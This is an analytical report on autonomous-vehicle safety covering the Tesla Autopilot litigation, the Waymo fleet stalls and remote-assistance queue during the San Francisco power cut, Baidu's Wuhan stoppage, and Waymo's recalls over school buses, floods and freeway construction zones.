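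Drivers can watch the road and still not be ready to act. Victor and colleagues (2018), mostly researchers at Volvo, had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, including people the researchers had told about the system's limits. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

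This is probably the most important experiment for driver assistance, because it separates attention from expectation. Gaze monitoring would very likely have detected that the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo were looking down, but it would not have helped most of the 21 drivers. To help them, the car must either make mistakes often enough to keep the driver sceptical, which is undesirable, or have an independent emergency brake.

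### Who is responsible when supervision fails?

Carmakers argue that a driver who agrees to supervise has a duty to do so. The Key Largo driver said that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs and that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Tesla blamed him alone, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, and said no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It added that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so punishing manufacturers for what those few do would lead to more deaths.

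A Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator fully and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. But a car that ignored the accelerator whenever it conflicted with the software's commands would create other hazards.

Critics reply that some drivers will predictably stop supervising, and that the carmaker, unlike the driver's victims, can design for this. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways, but the car allowed it on a rural road with a stop sign. Tesla had the 23 strikeouts in its records but did not significantly restrict this driver's use of the feature. After an earlier fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had asked six carmakers to limit such systems to suitable conditions and to monitor drivers more effectively, and Tesla did not respond.

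The lawsuit presented these criticisms as product defects. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the alleged defects while arguing against them: the car had no geofencing to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, no camera to monitor the driver, and no automatic braking for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber objects that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that braking for objects beside the road would cause more false alarms. The objection is reasonable for braking but weaker for the other two features, because General Motors had offered both on one Cadillac model since 2017.

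It is harder to show that these features would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching off Autopilot would not have stopped the driver from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone anyway. People without Autopilot also run that stop sign. One of the experts, Mary Cummings, made the plausible but untestable claim that the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the driver's record would probably have led to a suspension.

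Earlier, Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first such case with a third-party victim, who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot. In August 2025 the jury put about a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. It ordered Tesla to pay about $42 million as its share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

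Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages make no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Tesla also says that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the compensation, or about $127 million. Florida's attorney general has filed a brief supporting Tesla. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of manufacturers like Tesla died in committee in March.

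Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber over the Tempe crash, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver's guilt in the Key Largo crash is beyond reasonable dispute. That matters to a court dividing blame for the crash, but it gives engineers nothing they can change to reduce the number of crashes. If a known share of drivers will look away, a design that assumes constant attention has a known flaw, regardless of who pays for the damage.

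### What cars can borrow from aviation

After Air France 447, BEA recommended regular practice in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider a cockpit display of the wing's angle to the air. According to *Flying*, the investigators also wanted better simulators and more realistic exercises. In 2013 the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls, mainly because of another 2009 stall accident near Buffalo. European regulators introduced similar training.

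Boeing changed the 737 MAX before it returned to service in late 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time it detects a steep angle, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also practise the failure in a simulator. The design changes probably matter more than the training, because they make the emergency rarer and less severe instead of relying on pilots to react faster.

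Pilot training transfers poorly to private cars. Airlines select their pilots, test them regularly and put two in the cockpit, while a car owner may not read the manual and may then receive a software update overnight. This kind of training transfers better to professional test drivers, who can take breaks, work in pairs and practise sudden failures on a closed track.

Displays could help drivers if they show early that the automation's confidence is low, for example by marking which obstacles it has detected. But a driver who studies the screen is not watching the road, and the screen cannot mark an obstacle that the detector has missed. Designers who use a learned detector can therefore only partly follow Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously.

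Limits on where people can use the automation carry over well when a map is enough to enforce them. Limits that depend on fog or rain are less reliable because, as the National Academies warn, the software that judges those conditions will also make errors.

Cars can also stop, which an airliner cannot do in mid-air. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A car whose driver ignores repeated warnings can slow down, switch on its hazard lights and pull over, and several manufacturers already sell systems that at least stop the car. This works when a driver has fallen asleep on a clear road, but not when the software has failed to detect an obstacle two seconds ahead. In that case the car needs an independent brake or a lower speed.

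## What happens when a whole fleet needs help at once?

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over. When its software has low confidence in how to proceed, the car can stop and request remote assistance, which is advice or information from a person elsewhere who does not steer. One agent can support dozens of cars because they seldom need help at the same moment. But a single power cut, flood or lost network connection can cause hundreds of cars to request help within minutes.

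### Saturation and decompensation

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility starts from the assumptions that resources are always limited and conditions keep changing. Every unit, whether a person, a team or a company, can therefore adapt only so far, and each surprise uses up some of this capacity. A unit is saturated when current demands have used all of it. Woods wants managers to monitor the risk of saturation, which depends on how much capacity a unit has left and how much present and upcoming events will need. A brittle system is one that cannot extend its capacity enough to control this risk.

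For example, an intensive care ward with nine of its ten beds occupied may treat every patient well, so a report on their care would show no problem. But one road accident with two serious injuries would saturate the ward. It would have more graceful extensibility if it could quickly open extra beds in the recovery room.

Decompensation happens when disturbances keep growing until a system runs out of ways to respond. At first the system's responses compensate for the disturbances and partly hide them, much as the automatic controllers Bainbridge described hid a growing fault. Then performance drops suddenly. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, add that people may work at cross-purposes, each doing what makes sense locally while harming the whole, or may rely too long on methods that once worked.

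The theory rests mostly on case studies. Moerman (2022) applied it to the introduction of new trains on a railway and made a first attempt to assess it, but its general propositions still need testing. Its definitions are still useful because they give an operator a reason to measure spare capacity as well as current performance.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. It gave this timeline:

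| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals are dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for remote assistance rise far above the usual number, and answers come late |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

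Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks an agent to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Just over 800 cars had entered the area, according to a company clarification reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Several accounts of the day mention more than 1,500 stalled cars because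 they confuse stops with cars.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked at two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo's emergency hotline was saturated too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), however, Mayor Daniel Lurie describes reaching Waymo's chief executive by phone and asking for the cars to leave the streets immediately, which the company did. It is unclear whether Waymo would have suspended its service at 5:55 without that call.

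This looks like decompensation. The agents kept up for about five hours, and anyone watching the cars would have seen few problems. Waymo told the city that requests grew as the outage lasted into the evening, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. Nightfall, at about 5 pm in late December, may also have made the junctions harder to judge, though Waymo does not give this as a cause.

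### Was it foreseeable?

Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge". It said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo kept the same rule as its fleet grew, which is close to what Woods and Branlat mean by relying too long on past success.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That is mostly right, since the cars waited as Waymo had designed them to. But software also controls how often a car requests help, and Waymo's remedy included a software update.

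Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed that the situation was exceptional, saying that "California loses power all the time". Her criticism is convincing. Nobody could have predicted the date of the substation fire, but anyone doing an STPA of the whole fleet would have asked what happens if an agent answers too late, and a citywide power cut is an obvious reason for late answers.

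Some experts initially suspected that the power cut had also disabled the mobile network, leaving cars unable to reach the agents. Waymo later blamed the backlog instead. The high share of cars that drove on by themselves fits a slow queue better than a broken connection, although some cars may have had both problems.

The public still lacks the most useful numbers. At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo admitted only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo initially treated the number of stops as confidential but disclosed it three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

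### A model of the queue

A simple model, using assumed numbers rather than Waymo's data, shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 1,000 cars are in a city where a third of the signals are dark. Each moving car meets 12 signals an hour, four of them dark, and asks for help at 40% of the dark ones, or 1.6 times an hour. Twenty agents each need one minute per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour.

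If all the cars kept moving, they would make 1,600 requests an hour, which is 400 too many. But a car that is standing still makes no new requests. The queue therefore grows until the moving cars ask exactly as often as the agents can answer. If S cars are standing still, then

(1,000 − S) × 1.6 = 1,200

which gives S = 250. With 250 cars waiting and 1,200 answers an hour, each car stands for about 12 minutes, although its request takes an agent only one minute.

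If the cars requested help at 20% of dark signals instead of 40%, they would make at most 800 requests an hour. About 13 cars would be standing at any time, and agents would already be helping nearly all of them. Halving the requests would therefore cut the number of standing cars by about 95%.

The size of the power cut has an equally abrupt effect. With the original 40% rule, the agents reach their limit when a quarter of the signals have lost power.

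| Share of signals that are dark | Cars standing still | Time each one stands |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | about 16 | about 1 minute |
| One third | 250 | about 12 minutes |
| One half | 500 | 25 minutes |

The fleet is brittle in Woods's sense, because it can cope with a power cut affecting a fifth of the signals but would do much worse if the cut affected a third. A manager who had seen it cope with the smaller cut might reasonably expect the larger one to be only a little worse.

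The model leaves out some effects that would make matters worse. Stopped cars slow the traffic behind them, including other driverless taxis, and agents may need longer to deal with a junction that is already jammed. But cars in slow traffic also reach fewer signals, so they request help less often. Outsiders cannot check the model against what happened because the real waiting times are not public. Its staffing is realistic, though. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has 70 remote agents for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, compared with one for every 50 in the model.

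When a single car reaches a dark junction, asking an agent first is a sensible precaution that takes perhaps a minute. If 1,000 cars follow the same rule, 250 of them wait in the road for 12 minutes at a time. No test of a single car, however long, would reveal this danger, because it comes from many cars sharing a small group of agents. A company that staffs as if requests were independent makes the same mistake as an engineer who multiplies the failure rates of two sensors that share a cable.

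### When stopping is not safe

A stopped driverless car can still be hit from behind or block an ambulance, although designers often treat stopping as the safe response to uncertainty. Stopping removes the danger from the car's own speed, but the remaining danger depends on where the car stops, for how long, and how many others have stopped nearby. Two cars stopped side by side, for example, block a two-lane street that would be passable with only one.

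California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's new rules for autonomous vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under a literal reading, a car stopped in the middle of a junction might qualify, since the definition does not mention blocked roads. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says the industry's J3016 standard should set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. That seems fair if the car needs a remote person's help to clear the lane, because it is then not doing all of the driving itself.

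Stopping is more dangerous on fast roads. On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, including major ring roads. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped and that several drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Police reported no injuries and said the preliminary cause was a system failure. Baidu had not published the exact cause when a limited service returned to outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

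Passengers' experiences also depended on where they stopped. One passenger reached an agent within seconds of pressing the emergency button, then opened the door and walked away. Another was stuck for nearly two hours on an elevated road, where getting out would have been dangerous.

More agents would not have helped cars that could not contact them. A draft Chinese national standard, finished in June 2026, therefore requires a car to respond reasonably on its own when communication or remote assistance fails. On a ring road, the car would probably have to keep driving slowly to the next exit or hard shoulder. That is harder to engineer than stopping, because the car must still drive safely while something is wrong.

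### What the remedies cost

The model allows a rough comparison of the main remedies, still with a third of the signals dark.

| Remedy | Cars standing still | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | Blocked junctions |
| Ten more agents | about 28 | 87,600 extra hours of staff time a year, if they are always on duty |
| Priority for the most urgent tenth of requests | 250, but the urgent ones for only about a minute | The other cars stand for nearly 14 minutes |
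| Cars ask half as often | about 13 | About 800 more crossings an hour without a human check |
| Recall of 300 cars beforehand | about 25 | Fewer trips, and somewhere to put the cars |

Reserve staff are the most flexible remedy because they can help with problems nobody anticipated, but they are expensive if they sit idle until the next disaster. A company can reduce the cost by training people who normally do other work, though these people will have less practice and may take a while to start. Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Cummings wants the federal government to require backup remote operations. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings both call for additional permits once a fleet exceeds a certain size. This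 makes sense because whether a company has enough agents depends on the size of its fleet, not on how well each car drives.

Setting priorities takes few resources and is most valuable when some stopped cars do much more harm than others. A car in front of a fire station should not wait behind 200 cars at quiet junctions. Smith adds that poor sorting of requests can lengthen the delays caused by a shortage of agents, and that some cars have to move before others can. The software therefore needs to consider the whole jam, not each car separately. Waymo says it has introduced a form of triage, but triage does not shorten the queue, and it can fail if the company does not know which car is blocking an ambulance. In December, the dispatchers who had that information were waiting on hold. California now requires operators to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

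Letting cars act without confirmation removes the most requests for the least money, but gives up a check that may sometimes prevent a crash. Suppose one agent check in 10,000 prevents a dangerous crossing. Skipping 800 checks an hour during a six-hour power cut would then allow about one dangerous crossing for every two such power cuts. Whether that is better than having 250 cars in the road depends on how often the checks actually prevent a dangerous crossing, which Waymo has not disclosed. Agents also make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

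Waymo's main fix should give up less safety than this calculation implies. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there a reason to expect dark signals. Most of the cars' requests had been about the same event, so one well-founded answer can replace hundreds of separate ones. But if someone marks the wrong region, or a car misses a signal that is still working, the mistake could affect many cars at once.

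Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Speed matters because, in the model, about 60 cars are standing ten minutes after the overload begins and about 200 after an hour. Combining the number of dark signals with the number of cars nearby would give an even earlier warning, since Waymo already knew about some dark signals at noon.

Recalling cars early can reduce service less than expected. In the model, without a recall, 750 cars keep moving and 250 block the road. If the company recalls 300 in advance, about 675 keep moving, so it loses only a tenth of its working fleet and clears the junctions. But it has to act while everything still looks fine, and it will sometimes recall cars for a power cut that ends ten minutes later. Waymo said that it did not cancel trips immediately in December because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations.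 Recalled cars must also cross dark junctions on the way, and a depot without electricity may not be able to charge them.

City officials may make this decision for the company. California's rules let them order driverless cars out of an emergency area, and The Robot Report gives the time limit as two minutes. Cars waiting 12 minutes for an agent would miss that deadline unless they could leave without an answer.

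The next large jam, which had a different cause, came after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio district, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). This jam doesn't show whether the fix for dark signals works, but Waymo knew the date in advance and could have kept more cars away. Lurie later wrote that the manual controls meant to let emergency crews move the cars had reportedly not worked as designed.

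Keeping driverless taxis away from every big event would also harm people who need rides. In ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Smith accepts such restrictions as a short-term measure in some situations, but notes that a janitor still has to get home at night and an emergency room technician has to get to the hospital. This harm will grow as more people depend on driverless taxis.

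Waymo withdrew cars early, before a storm on 18 November 2026. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams. The disruption appears much milder than during the December power cut, but this is only weak evidence that the early withdrawal helped, because a flood and a power cut affect a fleet differently.

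## Do operators of driverless cars find and repair failures in service?

Operators of driverless cars find failures in service and sometimes respond within hours, but showing that a repair has worked is much harder. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo identified a cause the next month and had updated all the affected cars by mid-November. A year later, US regulators opened a new inquiry because most of the violations they had counted came after the update.

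### From a software release to a recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. Waymo's software had an older feature meant to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. Using these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road.

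The dates come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which Waymo described the defect to NHTSA, the road safety regulator.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new version, which reaches most cars by mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is still out |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
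| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The older feature had caused no such trouble with the old predictions, and the new predictions may well have been better overall. The danger came from combining the older feature with the new predictions, as it did with the Mars Polar Lander's landing legs and software. Waymo's fix prioritized waiting for the bus over clearing the way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

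Waymo filed the recall three weeks after every affected car had received the new software. A recall like this is still useful because it puts the cause on public record and lets NHTSA investigate whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo filed it under some pressure. NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. In an email dated 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and whether it planned to file a recall. The Safety Board made its decision eight days later.

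The fault that prompted the recall may not explain every violation. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates the Atlanta incident to 22 September, the day of the first event on Waymo's list. Yet Sriram and Shepardson (2025) reported that Waymo first said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and the stop sign were not visible. Atlanta's schools later counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Any before 20 August must have had another cause.

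### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

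The November fix probably could not have prevented this. The car had stopped correctly, and it moved because a human agent gave it wrong information. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent did so. The remedy would depend on whether the cause was, for example, a poor video picture, a hurried agent or a confusing question.

An agent's wrong "No" is more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it can send the car past children who are crossing, while a wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait a little longer than necessary. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm every "No", although both might misread the same unclear video. It could also keep the car stopped while the car's software detects a stop arm. That would have worked in Austin if the software was detecting the arms there, but a false detection could leave a car stuck in the road.

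### Did the school bus fix work?

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's school district fitted cameras to all 519 of its buses in 2024, so its data on violations are unusually good. By 20 November 2025, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August. Five came after Waymo told the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates don't work, because some cars did not receive them until 17 November.

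The count had risen to 24 by mid-January, five more than about eight weeks earlier. Roughly three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate was about one violation per school week, down from about three every two weeks in the first three months of the school year. The fix may have helped, but with so few violations the difference could be chance.

In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. Even if the cars had met a stopped bus 50 times that day without a mistake, the 3/t rule, with encounters in place of hours, would only have shown that they fail in fewer than 6% of encounters. The parking lot also lacked the traffic that had caused the software's mistakes.

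The district had asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. That looks doubtful for Austin that winter. Drivers there illegally pass school buses a little over 7,000 times a year, or about 190 times per school week. At one violation a week, Waymo would match their violation rate only if its cars made up about one in 190 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus. That share seems too high for a fleet of at most a few hundred cars in a city of about a million people.

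On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, adds that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential.

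Most incidents came after the fix, so it did not end them, but it may still have made them less frequent. For example, if NHTSA had counted 15 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November 2025 and 25 in the 36 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. To judge the fix, outsiders would need the dates of the incidents and the number of buses that Waymo's cars met.

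Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is consistent with the public reports, in which the last Austin incident happened on 25 March and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370, a local radio station. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and the opening of the query. If violations had continued at one a week, a gap that long would be almost impossible by chance. So something has probably improved, as long as Waymo's cars still drive at school hours and the district still issues citations in the same way. But the improvement may have come from later updates rather than the fix that Waymo filed as the remedy. Citations are also an incomplete measure in cities whose buses have no cameras.

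Neither agency appears to have published a finding by early December 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### How operators look for failures

Operators find many problems through field monitoring. The cars record sensor data, software marks events such as hard braking, and staff review some of them. Waymo found the event of 22 September this way.

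One event rarely shows whether a problem is growing, so companies also track rates. A safety performance indicator is a measured rate with a threshold. If the rate crosses the threshold, some claim about the system's safety is probably false. Suppose a company claims that its cars wrongly pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters, and that its fleet meets 5,000 such buses a week. It should average at most one violation every two weeks. If the company sets the alarm at three violations in a week, chance alone will trigger it about once in 70 weeks at that rate. A software release that makes violations ten times as common has an 88% chance of triggering it in the first week.

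This calculation assumes that the company notices every violation. If the cars' own software counts the violations, a car that does not detect a stop arm will drive past the bus and also fail to record the violation. This is a common-cause failure of driving and monitoring. The cameras on Austin's buses avoided it because they were independent of Waymo's cars.

Near misses can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. Dietterich recommends that designers put a safety margin around each known hazard and have the system detect when it enters that margin, for example when a car comes too close to something or has to brake or steer violently. He also recommends counting near misses and anomalies, and these counts can serve as safety performance indicators.

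Sometimes a car keeps its distance only because a pedestrian jumped out of the way, which Dietterich calls a counterfactual near miss. To find one, software would use the recording to estimate how the pedestrian was moving and what she was probably about to do, then calculate how close the car would have come if she had continued instead of jumping. If she was walking towards the car's path at 1.4 metres per second and jumped back when she was 2.3 metres from it, one more second of walking would have brought her to within 0.9 metres, well inside a two-metre margin.

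The least reliable step is estimating what the pedestrian would have done. She may have been about to stop anyway, and a model that assumes everyone keeps walking would report false near misses when people stop at the kerb. Judea Pearl's theory of causality provides the mathematics for such estimates, but Dietterich considers the detection of counterfactual near misses a gap in current AI methods. The gap matters in the Austin school bus cases. In one, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. To judge how dangerous that was, an investigator has to ask what would have happened if the child had walked faster.

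Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and since mid-2025 companies have had five days to report the most serious ones. Most public comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers depend on these reports. But the rule covers only crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report cars that passed a school bus without hitting anyone.

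The public record of events without a crash depends on cameras, bystanders and what the company is willing to disclose. A paper by the California Assembly Transportation Committee quotes a warning that the public probably reports only a fraction of driverless cars' unplanned stops. Few people are on the streets late at night to notice them, and many would not think of calling 911.

### Regression tests and staged releases

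Before a release, developers run regression tests, which repeat saved situations to check that the new version still handles what the old one did. The simplest kind replays recorded sensor data, which works until the new version drives differently. If the new version brakes where the old one drove on, for example, the rest of the recording no longer matches the car's position, and developers need a simulation in which other road users react.

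The faults such a test can find depend on its details. Waymo's August release would probably have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped for a school bus. The fault would appear only if the simulated bus stayed stopped long enough, in the right traffic, for the software to calculate that the car was in the way. Developers can add that case once they know about it. The recall report gives no reason why Waymo's tests missed the fault.

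In a staged release, a company installs the new version on a few cars first and watches them before it updates the rest. This works well for frequent faults, but a fault that is rare for each car may only become visible once the whole fleet has it. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week for the whole fleet. If 5% of the cars had run the new version for four weeks, they would have received about a third of a citation on average, with a 70% chance of receiving none. Field monitoring finds more events than the police do, so the chance of missing the fault would be lower.

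### Flooded roads

Waymo responded much faster to a flood in April 2026. An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and it slowed down but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its operating rules the same day to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. Sixteen days later, it filed a recall for 3,791 vehicles while still developing a final remedy.

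This interim remedy suits a learned system well because nobody has to understand why the software drove into the water. Weather forecasts and maps are enough to decide where the cars may go, but forecasts miss some floods. The Miami Herald reports that, weeks after the recall, Waymo paused its Atlanta service when another car stopped in flood water. The car that blocked a flooded junction during the November storm shows that the problem had not gone away by the end of the year, though that road may have been too slow for the recall to apply.

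### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to passengers in November 2025. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either did not recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard.

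The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. It told SFist (2026) that it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings" into its software. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them a higher priority. It also slowed the car at signs that the car might already be in one, which limits the damage when recognition fails. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June.

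By November, Waymo cars were entering closed lanes again. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" despite the earlier corrections. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt at the construction site, then stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country as well. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

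Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal problem but had no final fix for the closed lanes, so the cars are staying off freeways for now. The DMV's restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

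Waymo was right to leave the freeways in May, because doing so removed the danger before anyone understood the cause. Its decision to return is harder to defend in hindsight. The first freeway trips came nine days after the update began, and Waymo can't have collected much evidence in that time about an event that had occurred on only a few days that spring.

### Why a repair to learned software is hard to confirm

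When a brake hose bursts, a mechanic can find the crack and replace the hose. The manufacturer has records from thousands of identical hoses, and a pressure test takes minutes. Most of these steps and records have no equivalent for learned software.

Failures can be hard to diagnose because different faults can cause the same behavior. A Waymo car may pass a stopped school bus because its software gives priority to clearing the way, because it cannot detect the bus's lights from where it is, or because a remote agent gives it the wrong answer. Fixing one cause leaves the others, so if another violation occurs, the operator can't tell from the violation alone whether the repair failed or a different fault was responsible. If the network is opaque, inspecting it may not settle the question.

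Developers can replay the original events on the new version. Suppose it now waits correctly in all 12 cases that led to citations. Passing these replays is necessary, but it shows with 95% confidence only that the new version fails in fewer than 22% of similar situations. Even this bound is too optimistic if the developers used the same 12 cases to create the fix. Simulated variations can improve the estimate, as long as they include whatever caused the original failures.

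Service data accumulate slowly. Waymo had been receiving 1.7 citations a week, so it would have needed about 18 school weeks with no citations to show that the fix had cut the rate by 90%. It filed the recall about three weeks after the rollout ended. Three weeks with no citations would have shown only that the rate had dropped below one a week, and Waymo did receive citations in that period.

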